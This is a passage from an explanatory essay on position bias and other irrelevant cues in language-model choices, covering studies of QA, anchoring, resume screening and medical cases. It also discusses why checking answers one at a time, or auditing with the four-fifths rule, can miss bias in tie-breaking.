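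Some of the evidence from Shi and colleagues is less circular. The pairs that the 15 judges disagreed on most were also those on which most of them showed position bias, although judges that lean toward opposite positions will disagree because of that bias. Human ratings of each answer would have removed the circularity but would not have separated the two explanations, because position consistency counts reversed choices, and a fixed push toward one position reverses more choices when the gap between the answers is small.

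### Taking the evidence away

Another approach is to make the same questions harder. Labruna, Gallo and Da San Martino (2025), in *Positional Bias in Binary Question Answering*, started from 7,609 Italian questions, each with a passage that contains the answer. They built three versions:

1. The model sees the passage, the right answer and a plausible wrong one, which Gemini 2 had written.
2. The model sees the same question and the same two answers without the passage.
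3. The model sees the question with two answers that have nothing to do with it, and no passage.

In two added English datasets, the better option is a matter of judgment. One has 14,346 pairs of answers from WebGPT, an early question-answering system, and human raters scored one answer in each pair higher than the other. The other dataset, Winning Arguments, has 807 pairs of replies from a Reddit forum where people ask others to change their minds. One reply in each pair had succeeded, and the models saw both replies without the original post.

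Five models answered every question in both orders. With the passage, Llama 3.1 8B scored 0.940 when the right answer came first and 0.846 when it came second, a difference of 9 points. With two irrelevant answers, the scores were 0.648 and 0.108. If every reply is valid, this difference is simply preference fairness with the sign reversed, so the paper's accuracy scores show how far each model leaned. In the table, positive numbers mean that the model favoured the first option and negative ones that it favoured the second:

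| Model | With passage | No passage | Two irrelevant answers | WebGPT | Winning Arguments |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | +9 | +37 | +54 | +47 | −35 |
| Gemma 3 12B | +1 | +3 | −18 | +17 | −52 |
| Gemini 1.5 | +2 | +15 | +35 | +30 | −49 |
| Gemini 2 | +2 | −7 | −27 | −5 | −30 |
| Phi-4 14B | +1 | −12 | +42 | +28 | −64 |

In all five models, position bias grew when the passage was removed, and grew again when both answers were irrelevant. Labruna and colleagues conclude that the bias grows "exponentially" with uncertainty, but their design cannot show this. It orders the three versions by uncertainty without measuring the distances between them, so a suitable choice of spacing could make any rising sequence look exponential. Even if the steps were equal, the growth would not be exponential, because the average size of the bias rose fivefold from 3 points to 15, then only a little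 more than doubled to 35.

The third version is also an odd case of uncertainty because both answers are wrong. "Accuracy" has no meaning there, since the score only records how often the model picked the answer the researchers had designated. The choice is close to a tie, which makes it useful for measuring position bias, but a model may be quite certain that neither answer is right. Llama and Gemini 2 gave neither "A" nor "B" in almost a quarter of their replies. Labruna and colleagues suggest that future studies should let models reject both answers.

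#### Could a fixed push explain these results?

Llama's results with and without the passage look like a change in behavior, but a fixed push could produce them. With two irrelevant answers, Llama picked the first in about 86% of its valid replies. Suppose that it has exactly the same habit when it sees the passage, but that the passage settles most questions. If Llama is firmly right on 83% of them, firmly wrong on 4% and torn on the other 13%, it will score

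- 83% + (86% of 13%) = 94% when the right answer comes first
- 83% + (14% of 13%) = 85% when the right answer comes second

These are almost exactly Llama's actual scores. We can't tell from the scores whether Llama gives position more weight without the passage or just has more questions on which position can matter.

The direction of the lean is harder to explain. A fixed preference for one position would always favour the same side, so these models' preferences must vary with the material. Phi-4 favoured the second option by 12 points when it had no passage, but the first by 42 points when both answers were irrelevant, under the same instructions. Gemma 3 scored 0.302 on Winning Arguments when the successful reply came first and 0.823 when it came second, but it leaned the other way on WebGPT.

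This also isn't what we would expect if models just relied more on position when unsure, because the lean should then grow without changing sides. Labruna and colleagues suggest that in online debates the stronger argument often comes second, as a reply to a weaker one, and that models may have learned this. Coming second would then be a sign of quality in the training data, but not in an experiment that presents the arguments in both orders.

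The comparison between the first two versions comes closest to the right test because it changes how much the model knows while keeping the question and answers the same. But the instruction also changed. The model had to choose the correct answer when it was given the passage, but when it wasn't, it had to choose the answer it considered more correct, or the more plausible one if neither seemed right.

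### Measuring certainty directly

The binary questions vary in expected difficulty, but they don't measure how sure a model is. *Anchoring Depends on Confidence and Post-Training in Language Models* (Owusu and Feldman, 2026) does measure confidence, but it studies a different cue. Anchoring is the tendency of a numerical estimate to move towards a number just mentioned, even an irrelevant one. One of the paper's 50 questions asks how old Mahatma Gandhi was when he died, and the prompt may first say that a slot machine stopped on 64 or on 79.

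For each question, the researchers scored the same nine answers and converted the scores into probabilities that added up to 100%. They defined certainty as the highest of these probabilities when the prompt did not mention a slot machine. They measured how much probability moved between answers when the prompt did mention one.

Across six models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, the slot machine shifted the estimates of more certain models less. An increase of one standard deviation in certainty was associated with about 4 percentage points less movement. With certainty controlled for, the accuracy of a model's original estimate had no detectable effect on how far it moved.

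A push of fixed size would also produce this result, because the researchers measured changes in probability, and the same push changes probabilities less when one answer is already far ahead. For example, adding 1 to the log-odds of one of the other answers would raise its probability from 10% to 23% in an unsure model, but only from 1% to 2.7% in a sure one.

The researchers could determine whether cues have more influence when the model is unsure by using the scores they already have. They would check whether the slot machine changes the log-odds between any two of the nine answers as much when the model is certain as when it is unsure.

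In some cases the movement may not be anchoring. Qwen2.5 7B Instruct's average estimate moved towards the low number on only half of the questions, which is what chance would produce. High numbers had a more reliable effect, moving its estimate in the expected direction on 86% of questions.

#### The effect of post-training

Owusu and Feldman also compared three stages of training. A base model has learned only to continue text, an instruction-tuned model has been trained further to follow requests, and the distilled models in this study learned from the output of DeepSeek-R1, a larger reasoning model. When they pooled the models, they found that certainty hardly predicted resistance in the base models, where one standard deviation more certainty went with about 1 point less movement, which they couldn't distinguish from zero. The drop was about 8 points in the instruction-tuned models and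 7 in the distilled ones. They conclude that post-training strengthens the link between certainty and resistance.

The results for individual models are less clear. In Llama, the link between uncertainty and cue weight was about as strong before instruction tuning as after (5.5 and 5.3 points). In Qwen, it was stronger after instruction tuning but weak in the distilled model. Owusu and Feldman suggest that the two base models express confidence on different scales, which hides the link when their results are combined. If so, the pooled comparison may partly reflect post-training making the scales more alike.

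The separate results also have a statistical problem. According to the paper, each model's regression gives every question its own baseline. But a model has only one certainty score per question, so the baselines can account for everything that certainty could explain. Comparing the three stages in log-odds and without those baselines would be safer.

### Do larger models rely on position less?

If position matters mainly when a model is unsure, models that know more should show less position bias. *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models* tested this on MMLU, a set of four-option exam questions in 57 subjects. The researchers put the right answer to every question in position A, then B, C and D, and subtracted the model's lowest accuracy from its highest.

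The smallest model, Qwen3 1.7B, had an average difference of 20.7 points across four styles of prompt. The difference was 5.4 points for the 8B version and 4.4 for GPT-5.2. The paper concludes that scale significantly reduces position bias, but almost all of the drop comes between 1.7B and 8B. The difference does not fall steadily among the larger models, as it was 3.8 points for Qwen3 32B and 6.6 for Qwen3 235B.

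Even the drop doesn't necessarily mean that larger models give position less weight. Suppose two models both answer "A" whenever they don't know, but one knows the answers to half the questions and the other knows 95%. Moving the right answers from A to another position would lower the first model's accuracy by 50 points and the second's by 5, although both have the same habit. To find out whether scale changes the habit, researchers would have to compare the models on questions where their score gaps are equally small.

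The same study also tested the models on parallel questions in other languages, which allows comparisons within each model. Qwen3 32B's difference was 2.9 points in English but 29.5 in Arabic. It may be able to answer fewer of the questions in Arabic, so a cue of the same strength would decide more of its answers. This explanation fits GPT-5.2 less well. Its difference was 20.8 points in Chinese and 6.0 in Arabic, and it seems unlikely that GPT-5.2 is so much less certain in Chinese than in Arabic.

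It is also hard to tell whether longer reasoning makes a model rely less on cues when it is unsure. DeepSeek-V3.2's accuracy depended less on position in its thinking mode, in which it reasons at length before answering, but it may have had fewer close choices to make after that reasoning. In grading tasks, more reasoning doesn't reliably reduce position bias. *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (2026) found that models choosing a score from a rubric favour certain positions in the list of scores. On one dataset, the paper's statistic for this bias in GPT-OSS-20B fell from 151 to 43 when reasoning effort went from low to medium, then rose to 58 at high effort.

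### Measuring the push itself

To separate the two explanations, researchers have to measure the push in logits and see whether it changes with the model's certainty. They can measure the push from position as in the portfolio experiment, then make the model less sure about the same pair, for example by removing a passage, and measure the push again. If the logits aren't available, they can sample each answer many times and use the log-odds.

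*BayesJudge* (2026) estimated one position effect for each of three judges that compared summaries. It found −0.11 for DeepSeek-V4-Flash, −0.57 for GPT-4o-mini and −2.35 for Claude Haiku 4.5, where negative numbers mean the judge favours the second option. Some of these judges are far more biased than others, but each estimate is an average over easy and hard comparisons, so it can't show whether the effect differs between the two. Testing that would require a term in the statistical model that lets the position effect vary with difficulty, and a measure of difficulty that doesn't come from the judge's verdicts.

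#### Blurred photographs

Atabuzzaman, Alomari and Thomas (2026), in *Investigating Length Bias and Robustness in LVLMs for Multiple-Choice Question Answering*, asked models to identify birds and dogs in photographs by choosing one of four written descriptions. The cue was length, with the correct description longer than the others in some questions and shorter in others. They then blurred the photographs, which gave the models less information without changing the options.

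On one set of bird questions, Qwen2.5-VL 7B was right 93.4% of the time when the right description was longer and 26.6% when it was shorter. When the photographs were blurred, these figures fell to 83.7% and 11.7%. The difference grew from about 67 percentage points to 72, and the paper concludes that length bias intensifies when the visual evidence is weaker. In log-odds, however, the difference was 3.7 both before and after blurring, so on this scale the blur made the model less accurate without changing the effect of length.

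This was not the general pattern. The paper reports enough scores to repeat the calculation for two models on four sets of questions. Blurring the images increased the effect of length by 0.3 to 1.1 log-odds in six of the eight cases, made no difference in one, and slightly reduced the effect in the other. So length seems to count for somewhat more when these models are given blurred images.

A length effect of fixed strength could still account for part of the increase, because these accuracy scores combine many questions. When the photographs are clear, some answers are so obvious that length cannot change them, and including those questions makes the average effect look smaller. The longer descriptions also contain more details that identify the animal, so length was not entirely irrelevant to the answer.

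#### Identical options

The portfolio experiment avoids the problem of combined scores because Buchanan and Foster had the logits for every pair. The push was nearly the same at every level of difficulty in Llama 3.1 70B but not in Gemma 2. In Qwen3 8B, even the direction of the push depended on the sample of portfolios. It averaged 0.3 towards the first option in the main sample and about 1 towards the second in randomly drawn pairs.

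The tests with identical portfolios show a much larger change. Qwen3 14B put more than 99.9% of the probability on one of the two copies, which takes an average gap of at least 7.7. When the portfolios differed, its average push was only 1.4. For Llama 3.1 70B, the gap between identical portfolios was at least 1.9 and the average push was 0.6. The gap was larger than the average push in six of the seven models with public weights. For some of them, pushes in opposite directions may have cancelled out and lowered the average, but Qwen3 14B favoured the first option throughout the range of portfolios.

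The push from position does not seem to grow gradually as the options get closer, even though this result could look like the best evidence that models lean on position when nothing else separates the options. If Qwen3 14B had a push of 7 or more in every close choice, position would have decided nearly all the pairs designed to be equally attractive, but it decided 39% of them. The very large push appears only when the two descriptions are identical, perhaps because the model then has no difference in content to respond to.

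Tests with exact copies may therefore be a poor guide to how a model makes other close choices. An employer who tests a model with two copies of one resume could find a far stronger position bias than the model would show between Behrens and Schultz, who are evenly matched but have different strengths.

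## When a cue breaks a tie and when it overrides a better option

Suppose a model shortlists Behrens when she comes first in the prompt and Schultz when he does. Position decided both answers. Either answer is fine if the applicants are equally good, but if the model rates Schultz higher, listing Behrens first made it pick the applicant it rated lower.

A tie-breaking effect occurs when a cue decides between options that are equally good by the standards the decision is supposed to use. An override occurs when a cue makes the decider choose an option that is worse by the decider's own standards. With greedy decoding and a push of 0.5 towards first place, both can produce the same pair of answers:

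- If the score gap is 0, whoever comes first leads by 0.5.
- If the gap is 0.4 in Schultz's favour, Behrens leads by 0.1 when she comes first, and Schultz leads by 0.9 when he does.

Someone who sees only the answers can't tell whether a cue broke a tie or overrode a better option, and asking again won't help because greedy decoding gives the same answer each time. The logits would show which happened, as they did in the portfolio experiment, but they aren't available for many commercial models.

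### Robust, fragile and indifferent preferences

*Fragile Preferences* gets around this by asking the same question many times at a temperature of 1, where the model's answers vary. For each pair, the researchers present both orders equally often and count how often each option wins overall. They then sort the pairs into three classes:

| Class | At temperature 0 | At temperature 1 |
|---|---|---|
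| Robust | The same option wins in both orders | No test needed |
| Fragile | Position decides | One option wins more than half the time |
| Indifferent | Position decides | Each option wins half the time |

In the paper's example, one option is worth 5, the other is worth 5.1, and being listed first adds 0.2. At temperature 0, the model picks whichever option comes first. If we treat these numbers as logits, then at temperature 1 the model picks the worse option 52.5% of the time when it comes first and 42.6% when it comes second. The average across both orders is 47.5%, so the preference for the better option is fragile.

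If the position bias is equally strong in both orders, the option with the higher score always wins more than half the time overall, but the margin can be tiny. Suppose the model prefers Schultz by 0.5 and the position bias is 4. He wins 98.9% of the time from the favoured position and 2.9% from the other, or 50.9% overall. Without the bias, he would win 62% of the time.

A finding of indifference therefore depends on how many times the researchers ask. They compared each pair 600 times, enough to detect a preference only if one option wins at least about 54% of the time. They would usually have classed the pair in their own example as indifferent.

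### What the comparisons found

The study asked GPT-4o-mini, Claude 3 Haiku and Llama 3 8B to choose the better of two colours for a child's room and the stronger of two resumes. Each model had one colour pair and one resume pair at each of four levels of quality, for a total of 12 pairs of each kind across the three models. The researchers chose pairs in which neither option consistently won, so the results can't show how common robust preferences are. For the resumes, they used two names that the models treated almost alike, Ashley Williams and Emily Smith, and swapped them between the resumes.

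The models had a statistically significant preference in 8 of the 12 colour pairs and 5 of the 12 resume pairs. Chance alone would produce about one such result in 24 tests. Seven of the 13 remain significant after a strict correction for the number of tests, so at least some of the preferences that position had hidden were real.

Llama's choice between burgundy and hot pink is one of the clearest cases of position overriding a preference. It chose hot pink 65% of the time, and it chose whichever colour came second 84% of the time. It follows that hot pink won about 99% of the time when it came second, and burgundy about 69%. In logits, that is a preference of about 1.9 for hot pink and a bias of about 2.7 towards the second option. These estimates are rough, because a small error in the 99% changes them considerably. Without the position bias, Llama would have chosen hot pink about 87% of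 the time. At temperature 0, it chose burgundy whenever burgundy came second.

The paper calls such choices "strictly inferior" based on what the model itself chooses at temperature 1, though a parent might well prefer burgundy.

Some of the apparent ties are less informative. Even at temperature 1, GPT-4o-mini chose the first resume in almost every comparison of the best resumes and the second in almost every comparison of the weakest. Both pairs came out almost exactly even in the longer test, but they would have even if the model moderately preferred one resume.

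*Utility Engineering* (2025) instead argues that a model that always answers "A" has learned to express indifference in the only way a forced choice allows. Averaging the answers over both orders, so that always answering "A" counted as an even split, improved predictions of the model's other choices. But averaging cancels much of the position bias, so it would help whether the options were tied or position was hiding a small preference. *Utility Engineering* also found that order effects become rarer in larger models, but wider score gaps could explain this, as with the exam questions.

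### Position bias and gender bias

*Fragile Preferences* also compared men with women, using the same resumes in both orders, for 1,024 comparisons per model at each temperature. At temperature 1, GPT-4o-mini chose the candidate in its favoured position 92.8% of the time, Claude 84.3% and Llama 86.5%. They chose the woman in about 56%, 59% and 61% of comparisons, respectively. The researchers conclude that position bias is stronger than gender bias.

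The paper's main text gives Llama's position bias as 72.3%, but its appendix gives 86.5%. The 86.5% figure matches the results for the four quality levels. Counting the second position as the favoured one for "good" resumes, where Llama favoured the first, gives 72.3%.

The comparison also makes gender look less important than it is, because a strong position bias can hide a gender bias just as it hides a preference between resumes. With the weakest resumes, GPT-4o-mini always chose the second candidate, so men and women each won half the time. With the "good" resumes, it chose the first candidate 40.6% of the time when she was a woman but only 6.2% when he was a man. Position shifted the log-odds of these choices by about 1.5, and gender shifted them by about 1.2. With the best resumes, Claude had no significant position bias and chose women 71% of the time.

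Position was still the stronger cue overall, though by less than it appears from the percentages. The gender effect may also include preferences for particular names, and the researchers did not try to separate the two.

### How a third option can expose a hidden preference

A tester can sometimes uncover a fragile preference from greedy answers alone by bringing in another applicant. Suppose the model scores Schultz at 5 and Behrens at 5.1, and first place adds 0.2. The tester compares each of them with a third applicant, Ortiz, whom the model scores at 5.25:

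| Pair | Scores when the first-named applicant leads the list | Scores in the other order | Who wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behrens and Schultz | 5.3 to 5.0 | 5.1 to 5.2 | Whoever comes first |
| Ortiz and Schultz | 5.45 to 5.0 | 5.25 to 5.2 | Ortiz both times |
| Ortiz and Behrens | 5.45 to 5.1 | 5.25 to 5.3 | Whoever comes first |

Ortiz beats Schultz in either order but beats Behrens only when listed first. The tester can infer from this, without seeing any scores, that the model scores Behrens higher than Schultz, because Ortiz would do equally well against both if their scores were equal.

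Most third applicants would not reveal the hidden preference. Ortiz's score has to fall between 5.2 and 5.3 or between 4.8 and 4.9. In the lower range, he would lose to Behrens in both orders but only sometimes to Schultz. Each range is as wide as the hidden preference, so the smaller the preference, the more applicants the tester has to try.

The method also assumes that each applicant has a single score, fixed across comparisons. *Measuring the Inconsistency of Large Language Models in Preferential Ranking* (2024) found that models' pairwise preferences often failed to form a consistent ranking and were sometimes circular. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (Chawla, Thompson and Young, 2026) tested seven models on four tasks and found that a mixture of several rankings often explained such inconsistencies better than a single ranking. A model might rank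 applicants by seniority in one comparison and by engineering background in another, and Ortiz could then beat Schultz without Behrens being better overall.

A third applicant who closely resembles one of the first two is especially misleading. For example, Behrens with a water treatment certificate may beat the original Behrens in both orders but beat Schultz only when listed first. By the same reasoning, Schultz would be better than Behrens. Adding a certificate to Schultz's resume instead could lead to the opposite conclusion. If both happen, the applicants are probably incomparable by the model's standards, as in Chang's small-improvement test. Trying several quite different third applicants would show whether the results agree.

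### When the model has the right answer

An override is easier to recognise when the question has a right answer and the model has separately given facts that imply it. Lehmann, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Knowing the Facts but Choosing the Shortcut*, asked ten models questions such as which of two rivers is longer, and separately asked them for the length of each river. If a model gives 2,850 km for the Danube and 1,230 km for the Rhine but answers that the Rhine is longer, its answer must be based on something other than its own figures.

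The questions covered ten kinds of thing, from the heights of mountains to the hotness of peppers. The models' own numbers gave the right answer considerably more often than their direct comparisons did. Lehmann and colleagues examined three cues that might explain this:

- **Order:** which of the two the question mentions first.
- **Popularity:** which has more page views.
- **Co-occurrence:** which name is more closely associated with words such as "longest".

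Famous mountains tend to be tall, so a model that relies on popularity may look as if it knows their heights. The researchers therefore built a set of questions in which each cue pointed to the right answer half the time, independently of the other cues and of the model's own numbers. They then calculated the ratio of the model's accuracy when a cue was right to its accuracy when the cue was wrong.

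Order had the largest effect of the three cues in every model. Qwen3 1.7B was nearly twice as likely to be right when the larger item was in the model's favoured position (a ratio of almost 2). The ratios were about 1.1 to 1.25 for popularity and about 1.05 to 1.15 for co-occurrence. In most of the small and mid-sized models, order mattered more than whether the model's own numbers were right. For the smallest models, a simple formula based only on the three cues predicted the answers better than the models' own numbers.

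Some of these contradictions are reasonable. When a model's height estimates are uncertain, guessing that the more famous mountain is taller may work well, and the larger models did rely on cues more when their estimates were close or unreliable. But this can't justify using the order of the names. The estimates are also an imperfect measure of a model's knowledge, since they sometimes changed with the wording of the question.

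An override can even lead to the right answer if the model has mistaken the shorter length for the longer one and the cue reverses its choice.

### When a prominent detail displaces the decisive one

In February 2026, a question about a car wash spread on social media. You want to wash your car, and the car wash is 50 metres away. Should you walk or drive? Most models recommended walking, even though the car has to be there to be washed.

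For someone who wants to wash their car, driving to the car wash is clearly the better option, whereas the choice between Behrens and Schultz is close. In *The Model Says Walk*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) measured how seven open-weight models scored walking and driving when the car wash was 100 metres away. Six favoured walking, with average margins ranging from 2.2 to 13.8 in log-odds.

The researchers then varied the distance from 10 metres to 100 kilometres and compared the results with those for a trip to a coffee shop. The preference for walking fell with distance in much the same way for both trips. Distance would not have affected the car wash answers if the models had accounted for the need to bring the car. That need lowered the preference for walking by a roughly constant amount, between 2.0 and 10.1 depending on the model. The six models that failed did not switch to driving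 until the distance reached a threshold, which ranged from 200 metres to 3 kilometres.

GPT-OSS-120B correctly recommended driving, but distance affected its scores too. It only weakly preferred walking, even for coffee 10 metres away, so a modest push towards driving was enough to produce the right answer. A right answer can therefore be as ambiguous as a swapped pair. Testing whether a model takes the need for the car into account requires also asking about walking to the car wash to buy a gift card, when the car isn't needed.

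Li and colleagues built 100 pairs of questions in this way, changing one fact so that the right answer reversed. Ten models chose the more cautious option 12% to 39% of the time when it was no longer needed, compared with 10% for human raters. The models also still missed cases like the original. When asked whether to walk or drive across the street to have new tires put on a car, they chose driving only 46% of the time on average.

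Adding an irrelevant clause, such as one giving the colour of a couch's cover, barely changed the models' answers to these questions. The colour doesn't suggest either option, but a distance of 50 metres suggests walking.

#### Do the models know better?

The car wash answer is an override only if the model knows that the car has to be there. Wu, Xue and colleagues (2026) argue in *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?* that models usually have the knowledge but fail to use it. Their benchmark contains 1,145 requests with an impossible premise and distracting numbers, such as a plan to carry water in a slotted spoon. The best of 12 models, Claude Opus 4.7, avoided the trap 54.8% of the time, and eight did so less than 30% of the time. The researchers selected requests that had made a model fail, so these results don't measure how often models fail in everyday use.

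To test for hidden knowledge, the researchers returned to cases in which four of the models had detected the problem but complied anyway. More than 90% of the new answers were correct when the researchers pointed out the trap or asked about the fact on its own.

This is good evidence of an override in those cases, but the test included only answers in which the model had shown that it recognised the problem. Between 29% and 60% of each model's answers never mentioned it. In those answers, some models may have recognised the problem without saying so, while others may have missed it.

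### A contextual detail in a medical case

Medical diagnosis is harder to classify because a detail that stands out may also be good evidence. *Contextual Cue Susceptibility in Clinical AI* (Nadkarni and Omar, 2026) presents 100 cases, each written with and without one added detail that suggests a less probable diagnosis. In one, a 22-year-old man has had a fever, a cough and muscle pain for five days. The intended answer is an upper respiratory infection, but the added detail, that he returned from Nigeria about a week before, suggests malaria.

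On 21 of the cases, the researchers compared 22 models with 47 clinicians and medical students. The detail raised the share of people who chose the suggested diagnosis from 2.0% to 27.8%. Among the models, the share rose from 1.4% to 84.9%. Three of the strongest models available in June 2026 did better than the rest, but their share still rose from 0.1% to 59.4%. The researchers had turned off the models' reasoning, so these figures may not apply when it is on.

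The effect was also unusually large in those 21 cases. Over all 100 cases, the share in the main panel of 20 models rose from 23.1% to 57.9%. That implies a rise from about 29% to 50% in the other 79 cases, where the models often disagreed with the intended answer even without the detail.

The main difficulty is that a trip to Nigeria does make malaria more likely. Suppose 1 patient with malaria walks in for every 2,000 with an ordinary infection. If nearly everyone with malaria has recently been somewhere like Nigeria, but only 1 in 1,000 of the others has, then among patients who have made such a trip, there is about 1 with malaria for every 2 with an ordinary infection. An ordinary infection is still more likely, but slightly different figures could make malaria the more likely diagnosis.

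Physicians on the research team removed cases in which the added detail seemed to make the suggested diagnosis correct. Nadkarni and Omar also point out that participants agreed with the intended answer 86.3% of the time, but that was without the detail, and agreement fell to 54.6% with it. The study therefore shows that the detail influenced models much more than people, but it doesn't show how often the models were wrong to be influenced.

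The models' answers also depended on what the researchers asked them to prioritise. Across all 100 cases, the three strongest models chose the suggested diagnosis 50.7% of the time. This fell to 25.6% when they were told to give weight to common causes and rose to 73.5% when they were told to avoid missing rare or serious conditions.

### Whose standards count

The employer and the model may disagree about whether two applicants are tied. Suppose first place leads the model to shortlist Behrens. What has happened depends on both sets of standards:

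| | Model scores them equally | Model scores Schultz higher |
|---|---|---|
| **Equal by the employer's standards** | Tie-breaking effect | Tie-breaking effect and override |
| **Schultz better by the employer's standards** | Worse applicant chosen, but no override | Worse applicant chosen through an override |

A cue can override the model's preference without leaving the employer with a worse candidate. *Fragile Preferences* found that Claude 3 Haiku chose "Christopher Taylor" over "Andrew Harris" in 82 of 128 comparisons, although the researchers had balanced the resumes between the two names. If listing Harris first makes the model choose him instead, the model has gone against its own preference, but the employer had no reason to prefer Taylor.

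The opposite case is more worrying. Suppose the job requires experience with sewer systems, which only Schultz has, but the model overlooks this and scores the two applicants equally. If the model then picks Behrens because of position, the employer loses the better applicant. A tester who looks only at the model's preferences will regard the bias as harmless, because the model was indifferent between the two.

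A model may also have a firm preference when the stated standards don't favour either option. *Preference Reasoning under Indeterminacy in Large Language Models* (2026) examined such cases. Suppose someone ranks four fruits as apple, pear, plum and fig. We can't tell from the ranking whether they would prefer the apple and the fig or the pear and the plum. Models that picked an answer tended to favour the set with the highest-ranked item. This rule doesn't depend on the order of the options, so the preference would look robust if they were swapped, even though the person never gave the model that rule.

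Whether a model's choice is a mistake depends on the standards the decision is supposed to use, which have to be clear before the model is tested. The model's own scores only help explain how the choice happened. A doctor may rightly test for malaria first even if a cold is more likely, because missing malaria is more dangerous, but malaria would still be the wrong answer to a question about the most probable diagnosis.

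## Why checking each answer does not reveal the bias

Suppose the employer's standards are clear and two applicants tie by them. A careful recruiter rereads both resumes after every decision and asks whether the model's choice was reasonable. She could do this for a year without finding a mistake, even if the model gave every tie to the applicant whose resume came first.

The argument goes like this:

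1. When two options tie, either answer is acceptable.
2. A checker looks at one answer at a time and asks whether it is acceptable.
3. So a tied choice can never fail the check, whatever decided it.
4. Yet the same cue can decide every tied choice in the same direction.

Experiments on position bias show that models do habitually favor one option over another. Checking each answer does not reveal this bias when either answer is acceptable and checkers review one answer at a time. Sometimes, though, only one answer is acceptable, and some checkers review several answers together.

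### Could a better checker catch it?

When two applicants are tied and the model must choose one, either answer is acceptable. If the model may also answer "equal", naming one of the applicants is a mistake, and a checker can mark it wrong without knowing what caused it. But she has to recognise the tie herself, and she still won't learn which side the model tends to favour. Allowing "equal" also doesn't help an employer who has one interview slot left and has to choose someone.

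It also seems right that a decision is acceptable only if the decider made it for a good reason. A recruiter who settles a tie by skin colour does something wrong, however good the applicant she picks, but her choice alone doesn't show how she made it. Asking for her reasons might help if she is honest, but a model's stated reasons often leave out the cue that settled the tie.

Many evaluations compare answers with a key instead of checking whether they are acceptable. When two applicants are tied, the key must still list one as the winner. If the key's author picked winners at random, a model that always chooses the first applicant will match the key about half the time, as will a model that chooses at random. If the key comes from human reviewers who also favoured the first applicant, the bias will raise the model's score.

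A single answer carries a little evidence of bias. A model that always favours the first applicant will pick her in every tie, whereas a model that breaks ties at random will pick her half the time. By Bayes' rule, each tie that goes to the first applicant doubles the odds that the model has the habit. If the odds start at 100 to 1 against, one such tie brings them to 50 to 1 against, and ten in a row bring them to about 10 to 1 in favour. A checker who only marks each decision "reasonable" never combines this evidence.

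### A thousand pairings

Suppose a model compares an applicant from group X with one from group Y 1,000 times. In 900 pairings one applicant is clearly better, and these split evenly between the groups. The other 100 are ties, and the model gives all of them to X:

| | X wins | Y wins |
|---|---|---|
| Clear winner | 450 | 450 |
| Tie | 100 | 0 |
| Total | 550 | 450 |

The model has made no errors. It picked the better applicant whenever there was one, and when the applicants were tied, either answer was acceptable. Splitting the ties evenly would not have made it more accurate.

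It would also pass a standard employment audit. US regulators use a four-fifths rule. *Evaluating the Promise and Pitfalls of LLMs in Hiring Decisions* (Anzenberg, Samajpati and colleagues, 2025) applies this rule by dividing the selection rate of the least successful group by that of the most successful. A ratio below 0.8 suggests the process disadvantages a group. Here the rates are 45% and 55%, so the ratio is 0.82.

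If a share t of the pairings are ties and all of them go to X, while the rest split evenly, the ratio is

ratio = (1 − t) / (1 + t)

The ratio stays above 0.8 until ties make up more than a ninth of the pairings. With 20% ties, it would be 0.67 and the model would fail.

A statistical test detects the bias better than the four-fifths rule. If each pairing were a fair coin flip, a split at least as uneven as 550 to 450 would occur only about 0.2% of the time. But an employer with 100 pairings in the same proportions would see a 55 to 45 split, and chance alone would produce one at least that uneven more than a third of the time. In real hiring, nobody knows whether the clear cases should split evenly, so the employer could also attribute the gap to X having better applicants. The pattern is obvious when the ties are examined separately. Even with only ten ties, all of them would go the same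 way by chance just 1 time in 512.

#### An audit made only of ties

The opposite happens when an audit contains only ties. In *Beyond the Name*, Chen and Xiao (2026) gave nine open-weight models resumes for jobs in Sydney. The versions of each resume differed only in a closing section on community work and interests, which hinted at an Anglo, First Nations, Chinese, Indian or Vietnamese background. When the models had to pick a winner, the selection ratio against Anglo applicants was 0.39, which would severely fail the four-fifths rule. When the models could declare a tie, seven of the nine did so in at least 94% of pairs, and the disparity disappeared.

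Chen and Xiao conclude that the forced choice created the disparity, mainly through preferences for the first resume and for certain kinds of content. If these pairs appeared in both orders, as the study's other pairs did, position can't be the whole explanation, because a model that always picks the first resume would choose each side half the time. If an employer forces the same choice, the disparity will affect real applicants regardless of its cause.

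In head-to-head comparisons, a ratio of 0.39 means about 28 wins for every 72 losses. If a model split the 100 ties in the earlier example that way, X would win 522 pairings to 478, a ratio of 0.92. The same model would fail an audit of ties but easily pass an audit of ordinary applicants. Both ratios are correct, but the first measures how the model breaks ties, while the second also depends on how often ties occur.

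### Resume pairs with a known answer

With real applicants, it is hard to know which pairs are ties. *Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening* gets around this by building the pairs to order:

1. The researchers collected 186 job descriptions, mostly from technology companies, and used language models to list the required and preferred qualifications.
2. They generated a base resume with exactly the required qualifications.
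3. To make unequal pairs, they removed one to three required qualifications or added one to three preferred ones.
4. To make equal pairs, they copied the base resume, reworded it, and gave the copies different demographic signals.

Some of these signals were names associated with Black or White men or women. Others were explicit, such as an award from a professional association for one of the groups. There were 6,809 pairs, in random order.

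The study scores a model in two ways. Criterion validity is the share of unequal pairs in which it picks the more qualified applicant. Discriminant validity is the share of equal pairs in which it abstains. These are the results for software engineering jobs:

| Model | Criterion validity | Discriminant validity | Abstained on unequal pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.03 |
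| Gemma 3 12B | 0.96 | 0.37 | 0.04 |
| GPT-5 | 0.94 | 0.98 | 0.04 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.94 | 0.99 | 0.06 |
| DeepSeek 3.1 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.09 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.89 | 0.75 | 0.09 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.80 | 0.72 | 0.20 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.74 | 0.18 | 0.12 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.72 | 0.96 | 0.26 |

Gemma 3 12B is the clearest example of a bias that checking answers does not reveal. It did better than GPT-5 on pairs with a right answer, but on equal pairs it picked someone 63% of the time, compared with 2% for GPT-5. An employer who tested only for accuracy would have had no reason to prefer GPT-5.

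These scores also depend on the job. For nurse practitioners, GPT-5's discriminant validity was 0.84 and GPT-4o-mini's was 0.46.

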